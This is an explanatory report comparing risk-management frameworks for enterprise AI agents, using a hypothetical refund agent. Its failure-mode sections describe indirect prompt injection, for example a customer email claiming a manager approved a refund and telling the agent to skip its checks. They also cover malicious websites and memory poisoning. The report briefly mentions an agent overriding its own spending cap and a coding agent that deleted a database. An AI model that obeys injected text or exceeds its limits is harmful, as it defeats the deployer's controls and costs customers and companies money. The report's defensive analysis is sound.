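# Risk-management frameworks for enterprise LLM agents: their controls, their differences and the evidence that they work

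## What an enterprise agent is and how it can fail

An enterprise agent is a software system in which a language model plans steps and calls tools to reach a goal set by a company or one of its users. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. A tool is ordinary software that the model can use, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search internal documents and update business records. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether it built or bought the agent. Governments, standards bodies, security groups and vendors have responded with risk-management frameworks, which are documents on how organisations should identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems.

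The Singaporean regulator IMDA says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it relies on features that agents commonly share. They plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a user's goal. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by this standard, but it probably becomes one if it can also find and cancel an order.

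Large companies are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Adoption across all businesses is probably much lower. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), which uses a random sample, estimates that 19.2% of Canadian businesses use AI of any kind to produce goods or services.

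### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 10,000 customer emails a month. For each email, the agent looks up the returns policy in a document store, reads the customer's order record, issues a refund if the policy allows it, and writes a reply.

IMDA lists eight parts of an agent, and the refund agent has all of them.

| Part | What it does | In the refund agent |
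|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the input and produces text, including requests to use tools | A language model that the retailer rents from an AI company |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in plain language | A standing text that tells the model to be polite and follow the returns policy |
| Memory | Keeps information for later use, from past conversations or outside sources | Notes on a customer's earlier complaints, and the policy documents |
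| Planning and reasoning | Breaks the task into steps | Find the order, check the policy, decide, refund, reply |
| Tools | Connect the model to other systems | Policy search, order lookup, refund, email |
| Protocols | Give agents a standard way to communicate with tools and with other agents | The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tools, links the model to the order database |
| Controls | Limit what the agent can reach and do | A cap on refunds, with staff approval above it |
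| Logging and monitoring | Record what the agent did | An entry for every lookup, refund and reply |

These parts work in a loop. Suppose a customer emails that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Ordinary software gives the model the instructions, the email and a description of each tool. The model's first output is a structured request to run the order lookup with a particular order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The next output may request a policy search, and the one after that a refund. The loop ends when the model produces a final message or the software reaches its step limit.

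The model only produces text that requests a refund. Ordinary code then carries out the request in the payment system or rejects it. A refund cap in that code is a deterministic control, meaning it holds whatever the model outputs. An instruction to the model forbidding refunds above $100 is a model-based control, which works only when the model follows it.

### How retrieval feeds documents to the model

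The model has no information about this retailer's returns policy unless its input includes the policy. Retrieval supplies it by searching a document store and adding what it finds to the input.

In a common design, software first cuts the documents into short passages and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the kettle email comes in, the software computes an embedding for the question ("refund for item damaged in delivery"), finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to it and pastes them into the input before the model writes its answer.

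The answer depends heavily on what the search retrieves. Suppose the store holds both last year's policy, with a 60-day return window, and the current one, with 30 days. The two texts have almost the same meaning and therefore almost the same embeddings, so similarity of meaning is no basis for ranking the current policy higher. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list three weaknesses of this stage, among others: stale documents, passages planted by an attacker, and private material shown to the wrong user. They also point out that a control in one place does little for a leak in another. For example, training a model not to repeat private data from its training set won't help if the search gives it documents that the user has no right to see.

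### What an agent can do, and how freely it chooses

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in how much damage they could do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide for itself how to reach its goal.

What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions. It may work only in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect anything else, or it may have access to the company's internal systems and perhaps outside services. It may have permission only to read records, or also to change them. Computer-use agents have the widest range of actions because they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, and so can do nearly anything a person at that computer could do.

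This range is better measured by an agent's capabilities, the kinds of action it can carry out alone, than by its number of tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) argues for this approach because many products do the same job (several web-search services are interchangeable, for example), while a single connection can allow an agent to do many. The paper's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which lets an agent read proposed changes and also commit its own code. Similarly, if the refund agent's "order tool" can edit orders as well as read them, the agent has a power that the retailer may never have meant to give it.

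An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. The retailer could give the agent a fixed procedure for every email, or tell it to resolve complaints as it judges best. A member of staff could approve every action, approve only the significant ones, step in only for critical steps and failures, or just read the logs afterwards. IMDA observes that in most enterprise systems, fixed rules govern some of the work and the model has some freedom in the rest.

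An agent's autonomy and its range of actions vary independently. A software agent that can search and read any file without asking, but cannot change one, has high autonomy and a small range of actions. Another that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person to approve each step, has a wide range and little autonomy. The refund agent has a moderate range, since it can send money and messages but cannot, for example, change prices. The retailer still has to decide how much autonomy to give it.

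### Risk, controls and incidents

Risk combines the likelihood that something goes wrong with the impact if it does. The distinction between range and autonomy corresponds to these two parts. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions and the difficulty of reversing them raise the impact, while autonomy and the complexity of the task raise the likelihood of error. The list includes access to outside systems under both, since an agent that reads the open web is easier to attack and one that sends data to outside services has more ways to do harm.

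Both halves matter for the retailer. Suppose the agent pays a wrong refund of $50 on 1% of its emails, which comes to 100 errors and $5,000 a month. Suppose also that once in five years it exposes the whole customer database, at a cost of $300,000. Spread over 60 months, that is also $5,000 a month. The two risks have the same average cost, but they are very different to manage. The retailer can estimate the first fairly well by checking refunds against orders for a month. It has no record from which to estimate the second until a leak happens, and a small firm might not survive the leak.

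A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. If the order lookup returns only the sender's own orders, a leak through that tool exposes one customer instead of all, which reduces the impact. If a second check of each refund against the policy catches half of the mistakes, the likelihood falls, but 50 wrong refunds a month still get through. Those 50, worth $2,500, are the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

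Khoo and colleagues expect residual risk to stay significant even after an organisation has applied several controls, because the technology is changing so quickly. Inside Privacy's summary of a broad expert review, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, similarly reports that no combination of current methods entirely removes failures in AI systems generally. A deployer therefore has to decide how much residual risk to accept, and for some tasks a fixed workflow with no agent may be the sensible choice.

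An incident is an event in which a deployed agent caused harm, or broke a rule in a way that could have caused harm. Incident counts therefore include some violations that did no harm. For example, if an agent pays a $900 refund without the approval that the retailer's rules require, it is an incident even if the customer turns out to deserve the money, because the next unapproved refund might go to a fraudster.

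### The ways agents fail

The same bad outcome can have different causes. Khoo and colleagues recognise three general ones: the agent itself performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource it relies on malfunctions. For example, a retailer's agent might wrongly refund $50 because the model misreads the policy, because the customer's email contains text that tricks the model, or because the order database returns the wrong purchase date. The loss is the same in each case, but better instructions would not fix a faulty database.

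The mildest outcome is a wrong answer. A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by the model's sources, including a request to use a tool that does not exist. The refund agent might tell a customer that opened headphones are returnable when the policy passage in its input excludes them. It might also repeat last year's 60-day rule word for word from an outdated document. Comparing the reply with the retrieved passage would expose the headphones mistake but not the 60-day one, because the reply matches the outdated document.

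An agent with tools can act on its wrong answers. It may choose the wrong tool, or use the right one with the wrong input, such as by refunding $500 for a $50 kettle or refunding the wrong order. Some errors also affect some customers more than others. If the agent gives more generous outcomes to people who write fluent English, it is treating customers unfairly, even when each decision looks defensible on its own.

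An action can also be correct on the facts and still be unauthorised because the agent does not have permission to take it, as with the $900 refund. Attackers try to cause this kind of failure through prompt injection, in which they write text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or message that the agent reads. For example, a customer could add a line to an email claiming that a manager has already approved a full refund and that the agent should skip its checks. The model may act on that line because the retailer's instructions and the customer's words reach it in the same input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. They add that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that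 can write to a database.

The refund agent reads names, addresses and purchase histories, so it can leak them. An injected instruction might make it copy another customer's order into a reply. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The model may fail to identify a piece of information as sensitive, or the order tool may return any order whose number appears in an email without checking who sent it. In that last case the fault is in the tool, so a more capable model would leak just as much.

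Agents can also disrupt the systems around them. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries. The retailer's agent could do this if the order lookup timed out and it kept retrying, across hundreds of emails, until the website's checkout slowed down.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If the agent handles each email in five steps (read the email, find the order, find the policy, decide, act) and gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all five correctly in 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of cases, assuming the errors are independent. About 490 of the 10,000 emails then contain at least one mistake. A mistake at one step also usually affects later ones. If the agent picks the wrong order at the second step, it may apply the policy correctly to the wrong product, pay the wrong amount and then record a return that never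 happened. IMDA gives a supply-chain example in which one hallucinated inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much stock or too little.

Speed makes this worse, because the agent keeps answering at the same rate when it is wrong. The retailer receives 10,000 emails a month, or about 330 a day. If someone uploads a faulty policy document on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday, the agent will have answered more than 600 customers by then, and every reply that depends on that document could contain the same error.

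Several agents working together can fail in ways that none of them would alone. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Both do what their designers asked, but at the retailer, one agent would promise a customer a $300 refund and the other would refuse it. Separate tests of the two agents could easily miss this conflict.

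## The main frameworks compared

Most of the frameworks a company might use for its agents are voluntary, and they come from very different kinds of organizations. Singapore's government has produced the IMDA guide and the Agentic Risk and Capability framework (ARC), which Khoo and colleagues developed at GovTech, the government's technology agency, with a university researcher. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and a supplement on generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI. OWASP, a non-profit security group, publishes one top-ten list of risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. Google has published principles for secure agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a method called MAESTRO for finding threats to agents.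 The European Union's AI Act and a framework for US bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) carry more official weight.

| Framework | Status | Main audience | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary guide | Organisations that deploy agents | A proposed use of an agent |
| ARC | Voluntary guide | Central governance teams and developers | What an agent can do, plus its parts and design |
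| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guide | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | An AI system and the processes around it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | The organisation's management system |
| OWASP lists | Threat lists | Developers and security engineers | Weaknesses in an application |
| Google's principles | One company's published approach | Security leads and system architects | An agent's powers and who controls them |
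| MAESTRO | Threat-modelling method | Security engineers | The technical layers of an agent system |
| OCC | Supervisory guidance, not enforceable | Bank examiners | A bank's use of AI and its consequences |
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers and deployers | The purpose of an AI system |

### Singapore's two frameworks

IMDA published version 1.5 of its guide on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The guide builds on a 2020 framework for AI in general. IMDA wrote a separate guide because older principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness still apply, but organisations need to work out what they mean for software that takes actions.

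The guide has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. An organisation first assesses and limits the risks, which includes deciding whether an agent suits the task and restricting its access to tools and data. Second, it makes people accountable by dividing responsibilities among its staff and vendors and choosing which actions need approval. Third, it applies technical controls by testing the agent before launch, rolling it out gradually and monitoring it afterwards. Finally, it tells users what the agent can do and trains them to oversee it without losing their own skills. IMDA expects organisations to repeat these steps. For example, if the retailer described earlier found a run of odd refunds in its logs, it would reassess the limits it set at the start.

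IMDA shows how the parts fit together by applying them to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that launched with limited security controls and that people control through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle money or sensitive data, and prefers several agents with narrow roles to one with unrestricted access. Where possible, ordinary software should enforce human approval, because a model can bypass or fail to apply an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. Before launch, staff should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work.

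Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, and the additions suggest what practitioners found missing. IMDA added a discussion of risks that arise when several agents interact, and guidance on choosing between controls built into the system and controls in the prompt. It also added advice on managing changes, since a small change to a complex system can have a large effect. Finally, it added dependence on outside suppliers as a risk factor. A retailer that buys a finished refund agent may know little about how the agent works or processes data, which makes failures harder to foresee.

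ARC is narrower and more detailed. It divides an agent system into components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), design (how agents connect, what each may access, and how staff monitor them) and capabilities. It lists 13 capabilities, including business transactions, official communication, internet search and code execution.

Each risk in ARC starts from one of these elements, involves a type of failure and leads to a type of harm. For example, an order tool (the element) might malfunction by not checking whether a user has permission to see a record, which leads to unauthorised access. The draft register links 46 risks to 88 controls. Under ARC, organisations must adopt the most basic controls, should adopt or adapt a middle group, and should consider the rest for high-risk systems.

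The refund agent has the business-transactions capability, so the retailer would have to consider the risk of unauthorised payments. Under one of the listed controls, the agent only proposes a transaction and separate software executes it. The agent also writes to customers on the company's behalf, so it could make promises that the company cannot keep. ARC's controls for that risk include standard templates and human approval of sensitive messages. If the retailer removed the refund tool, the payment risks would disappear from its list, but the risks that come with any model or set of instructions would stay. The retailer would then score the remaining risks to decide which need controls.

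### NIST's framework and its unfinished work on agents

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what the system is for and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). For the refund agent, mapping would include identifying customers who could lose money if it wrongly refused a refund, and measuring would include estimating how often that happens.

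NIST's main framework has few technical controls. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) partly fills this gap by listing 12 risks, including confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), and more than 200 suggested actions. Khoo and colleagues criticize the NIST framework and the EU AI Act for setting out clear principles without examining specific technical measures. This criticism is fair for the main framework but less so for the profile, which recommends, for example, checking the sources and citations in a system's output. The profile is dated for deployers of agents because NIST wrote it mainly for systems that generate content.

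NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December, under the name *SI Risk Management Framework*. The draft keeps the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The OCC defines the term as covering everything that the government previously called AI, so it includes even a simple email-drafting assistant and does not indicate how capable a system is.

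NIST is also working on an overlay for agents, which would be closer to a list of security controls. An overlay selects controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and adapts them to one kind of system. For instance, an overlay for agents could take a general rule about user accounts and specify how it applies to the account that the refund agent uses to reach the payment system.

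NIST has not yet published an SP 800-53 control overlay for AI agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five "proposed use cases" but has no draft for either. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for a different use case, predictive AI, in January 2026. Fourteen months after the concept paper, companies using agents still had only the general plan. The overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they will probably protect better against attackers than against an agent's own mistakes.

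NIST's other project on agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), is a programme of work rather than a framework that a company could adopt. It began in February and has three strands: supporting industry-led standards, removing barriers to common protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity. Identity here means reliably establishing which agent is making a request and on whose authority. If five agents at the retailer share one login, the payment system cannot identify which of them sent a refund.

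The initiative opened with consultations on agent security, agent identity and barriers to adoption, whose deadlines fell in March and April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part because early participants could shape the voluntary standards before those standards influenced purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions.

By autumn, NIST was still doing preparatory work. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, continued a NIST blog series on agents' identity and permissions. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. Its intended audience includes people who deploy and govern AI systems. A shared vocabulary of attacks should help later standards, but it does not specify required controls for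 deployers.

The most concrete guidance from this period is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which contains ten voluntary practices, from preparing technical controls and monitoring for unexpected activity to shutting an agent down and informing the government. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also suit deployers.

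The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This could include the refund agent overriding its own spending cap without being told to, but not the agent paying a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in an email, though the retailer would lose money in both cases. A deployer that adopted this definition would need another category for successful attacks.

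### A standard for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, including data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. The organisation decides which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out.

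This is the only framework here designed for certification. An outside auditor can check whether the organisation meets the requirements and issue a certificate, which customers may ask for when choosing a supplier. The audit covers how the organisation manages AI, not the error rate of each agent. The retailer could have a sound process for approving policy documents, pass its audit, and still have an agent that quotes last year's return window because an employee forgot to delete a file. The standard should make it easier to find the cause and prevent a repeat, if people follow the process.

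### Threat lists and security principles

OWASP organizes its guidance by what can go wrong in an application. Each entry in its lists describes a weakness, gives examples and recommends ways to reduce it. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025) lists prompt injection first. Its other entries include excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than a system needs), weaknesses in the embeddings and document stores used for retrieval, and misinformation, which includes hallucination.

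OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, covers the risks that agents add. The first entry is attackers redirecting an agent's goal, and others include misuse of tools, abuse of identities and permissions, memory poisoning and failures that spread from one agent to another. The list has no separate entry for ordinary wrong answers. The retailer would therefore need both lists, because a false statement about the returns policy can lose a customer money even if nobody attacks the agent.

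Google's principles, as Khoo and colleagues summarise them, are that an agent should have a human controller and limited powers, and that people should be able to observe its plans and actions. Google combines deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning, so that one layer may stop what another misses. For the refund agent, software could reject any payment above $100 while a second model checked smaller payments for signs of manipulation.

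MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the wider environment in which agents interact. Security staff then carry out threat modelling, looking for threats in each layer and for attacks that cross between layers. The value of this exercise depends heavily on who does it. Khoo and colleagues consider it highly complex for developers without security training, and say the resulting controls rely heavily on human oversight.

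IMDA is more positive and treats threat modelling as an addition to ordinary risk assessment. Describing the exact steps an attacker might take leads to better-targeted controls than a general warning about attacks. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through a system. At the retailer, a trace would follow the text of a customer's email into the model's input and on to the refund tool. It would show that a stranger's words can influence a payment, and where a check could prevent this.

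The frameworks also overlap by design. Singapore's IMDA guide refers readers to OWASP for a fuller account of security threats, so a company that follows the guide may end up using both.

### Bank supervision and EU law

The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its framework on 4 November 2026. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, since separate guidance on model risk already covers other models. The framework's 16 components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An examiner might therefore look at what a bank permits an agent to do, what would happen if the agent failed, who is accountable, how the bank would keep working without the agent, and what evidence there is that the controls still work.

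The central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI creates or changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. If a lending agent wrongly approves loans, for instance, the bank should count the added risk as credit risk.

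The OCC framework is guidance for examiners and places no new duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes it as a supplement to existing practices and not a separate regulatory regime. Still, banks now know what examiners may ask about, and many will probably prepare answers.

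The EU AI Act creates legal duties, but the main ones for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on access to public benefits. A retailer's agent that issues refunds would normally not be high-risk, but an agent the retailer used to screen job applications probably would be.

Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system has to:

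- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls that data;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months;
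- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that assess creditworthiness, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. A company that builds its own high-risk agent also takes on the much longer list of provider duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses named in the Act, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys, which certain EU safety laws already cover. The European Commission had proposed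 a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Consumer and data-protection law still applies to what an agent does.

### Which controls the frameworks contain

The table below compares the frameworks on seven categories of control. A decision boundary defines what an agent may do alone, what needs human approval and what it may not do. Data freshness is how closely the information an agent uses matches what is true or in force now.

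"Specific" means a framework lists a measure or an entry aimed at the problem. "General" means it mentions the problem or has a broader heading that would include it, such as data quality. "None" means it does neither. The scores are based on the risks, controls and headings each framework lists, so its detailed guidance may cover more. The table omits MAESTRO because its controls depend on the threats each user finds.

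| Framework | Hallucination | Retrieval quality | Data freshness | Prompt injection | Decision boundaries | Human approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | General | General | None | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| ARC | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| NIST framework and profile | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | General | General | Specific |
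| ISO/IEC 42001 | General | General | General | General | General | General | Specific |
| OWASP, both lists | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Google's principles | None | None | None | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| OCC | General | General | General | General | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| EU AI Act, deployers' duties | None | General | General | None | General | General | Specific |
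| **Number with a specific control** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Data freshness is the only category without a specific control in any of the eight rows. ARC lists outdated websites as a risk, but its control for this is to prefer search results from verified, high-quality domains. That would not help the retailer choose between two versions of its own returns policy, since both come from the same trusted source. NIST's framework warns that training data can become stale, which is a different problem from an old file in a document store. OWASP notes that a model may rely on what it learned in training even when retrieval provides newer information, but has no separate entry for outdated documents.

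Some of these scores depend on judgement. A strict auditor could read the EU duty on relevant input data, or ISO's control on data quality, as a requirement to keep documents current. Counting both would raise the freshness score from zero to two, which is still the lowest in the table. Reading the requirements this broadly would also raise the scores for retrieval quality.

The lack of rules on outdated documents probably has two causes. Many of the frameworks come from security work, which focuses on attackers, and a document can become outdated without one. A general rule is also hard to write, because a stock level may be out of date within minutes while a returns policy can stay valid for a year. But a framework could still require each document to have an owner and an expiry date, so this difficulty does not fully explain the omission.

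Monitoring, by contrast, has a specific measure in every row, but the measures differ in substance. The EU Act requires a deployer to watch a high-risk system in operation and keep its logs. ARC's controls include automatic alerts when an agent's behaviour drifts past a set threshold. A company could do the monitoring the Act requires by reading a sample of logs each month, and would then miss a fault that ARC's alerts might catch within minutes.

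### Why the frameworks differ

The frameworks differ most in whether they cover only security or also the quality of the agent's answers. If a planted instruction causes a wrong refund, Google's principles, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO all offer relevant guidance. If the agent misreads the refund policy, limits on its powers would still cap the loss, but most of the security measures would detect nothing because there was no attack. IMDA and ARC address both kinds of failure, which is one reason they are a better starting point for deployers than a security framework alone.

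Khoo and colleagues chose capabilities as their unit of analysis partly because non-specialists can understand the risks of an action, such as sending money, more easily than the weaknesses of a protocol. Capabilities also let an organisation apply strict controls to powerful agents and lighter ones to simple agents. Security engineers start from threats because an attacker can combine several weaknesses that look minor on their own. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation because its audits and lines of responsibility can stay in place when it replaces a model.

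These choices also leave different gaps. A list of capabilities may miss an attack that combines several of them, and Khoo and colleagues themselves name such combinations as a common source of residual risk. A threat list can help an engineer restrict the refund tool without settling which manager accepts the remaining losses. Khoo and colleagues similarly describe OWASP's coverage of governance as thinner than its security advice. Their comparison deserves some caution because they are judging rivals to their own framework, ARC, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested ARC empirically.

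Frameworks also differ in how much they prescribe. Khoo and colleagues favour detailed controls because developers who know the requirements in advance can build them in and avoid wasted work. But a list that names particular protocols and attacks goes out of date quickly, so they recommend regular reviews. Principles last longer but leave more decisions to the deployer. "Limit the agent's powers" will still be good advice in ten years, but the retailer must still decide whether the refund cap should be $50 or $500.

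Engin and Hand propose tracking an AI system's decision authority, autonomy and accountability on continuous scales, and adding controls when the system crosses a threshold. Khoo and colleagues object that the scales and thresholds are hard to set. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies in part to ARC, whose users have to judge impact and likelihood on five-point scales.

The authorities that chose voluntary guidance mostly cite the pace of change. IMDA and the OCC both say they expect to revise their frameworks, and the OCC adds that banks differ in size, complexity and risk. A guide can change within weeks, as IMDA's did between May and June 2026, whereas changing the dates in the EU Act required amending the law. However, a company can ignore a voluntary guide without a direct penalty, while breaching the EU Act's deployer duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of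 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

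## From risk assessment to a list of controls

Of the frameworks above, ARC has the most explicit method for turning a description of an agent into a list of controls. A team works through five steps:

1. List the agent's components, design and capabilities.
2. Look up the risks that belong to each of these in the register, ARC's standard catalogue of risks.
3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood.
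4. Drop the risks that fall below the company's threshold.
5. Apply the controls that the register gives for the rest.

ARC has three levels of control, from 0 (the most basic) to 2. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* adds that teams cannot waive a level 0 control. One risk in the register can have controls at every level. For the risk that the model is not capable enough for its task, comparing several models before launch is a level 0 control, and human approval of high-impact actions is level 1. Reading the model's system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and limits, is level 2.

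GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* gives an example of how companies can adapt a control. One company might use its chat software to ask a manager to approve transactions above $1,000, while a financial firm might require two approvers for every transaction.

The levels are not entirely consistent. Human confirmation of high-impact actions is level 1 when the risk is a weak model, but level 0 when the risk is that the agent picks the wrong tool. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* recommends that teams comply with a control or explain why they don't, which seems to conflict with having a level that nobody can waive.

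### ARC's two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One, a research agent, takes a question, plans its work, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, communicating in natural language and searching the internet. The method identifies 38 risks that apply to this agent, based on these capabilities and on its components and design.

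The company in this example keeps a risk only if it scores at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact because a manipulated agent could cause harm well beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood because attackers have already done this without any special access. Ten risks meet both thresholds, and together they have 17 associated controls. The current register lists three controls for malicious websites: a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages (level 0), a filter that looks for injected instructions (level 0), and a preference for verified, high-quality domains (level 1).

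The coding agent builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It has seven capabilities, including running code, changing files and managing system settings, and 48 risks apply to it. One is that it deletes a database. Khoo and colleagues score the impact at 3, because the agent releases apps only into a test environment, and the likelihood at 4, because a coding tool from the company Replit had already deleted one. This agent is more dangerous, but its company is also more cautious and keeps any risk that scores at least 3 on both scales, which leaves 25 relevant risks.

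These totals illustrate the method but do not match the published register, which has only 46 risks, too few for a total of 48. Two of the research agent's ten relevant risks are numbered 53 and 54, so the totals probably come from an earlier, longer version. In the current register, 28 risks apply to the research agent and 37 to the coding agent. The paper's appendix scores the research agent's 28 risks and marks nine as relevant.

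### What happens when the threshold moves

Those 28 pairs of scores make it possible to test other thresholds.

| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Research agent's risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 (the company's choice) | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |

Using the coding agent's stricter threshold would not change the research agent's list of risks. GovTech Singapore also suggests example thresholds for conservative, moderate and aggressive organisations, which would keep nine, nine and eight risks respectively. The list barely changes because every risk with an impact of 4 also has a likelihood of 4 or 5, so none of the 28 is the severe but unlikely kind that organisations with different risk appetites would treat differently.

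The database leak in the earlier refund-agent example is such a risk. It costs the retailer $5,000 a month on average, the same as wrong refunds, but it comes as a single $300,000 loss once in five years. On GovTech Singapore's scales, the leak scores 4 for impact, the score for losses of $100,000 to $1 million, and perhaps 2 ("unlikely but possible") for likelihood. The moderate threshold requires at least 3 on both scales, so it would drop the leak, while the conservative threshold would keep it because it includes every risk with an impact of 4 or more, however unlikely.

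### How far the scores are judgement

The wrong refunds are almost certain, so they score 5 for likelihood. The impact scale does not specify a period, so they score 2 for impact if the retailer counts one month's losses and 3 if it counts a year's. Under the moderate threshold, the retailer has to address them only if it counts a year's losses.

Combining the scores adds another problem, because impact multiplied by likelihood is not an expected cost, though it looks like one. Each step up the impact scale is roughly a tenfold increase in money, while a step in likelihood has no fixed size. In its example of a fact-checking agent, GovTech Singapore multiplies the two scores and keeps only risks with a result above 9, which leaves six of 35. Under this rule, the retailer's leak scores 8 and is dropped, while the refunds score 10 or 15 and are kept.

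The research agent's scores also rest on conflicting assumptions. Khoo and colleagues give poisoned memory an impact of 3, partly because users should check the agent's output. They give unqualified medical, financial or legal advice a 4 because users are likely to trust it. Either assumption is defensible, but assuming in both cases that users check the output could take the advice risk off the list.

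A more serious weakness is that some scores already assume a control is working. For example, the risk of using a compromised model gets a likelihood of 1 because the research agent uses models from trusted providers. Using trusted providers is itself a level 0 control for this risk. The risk then drops out because of its low score, and the control that keeps it unlikely is left off the list. A team that later switched to a cheaper, unvetted model could miss the change in risk. Scoring each risk twice, first without controls and then with them, would avoid this.

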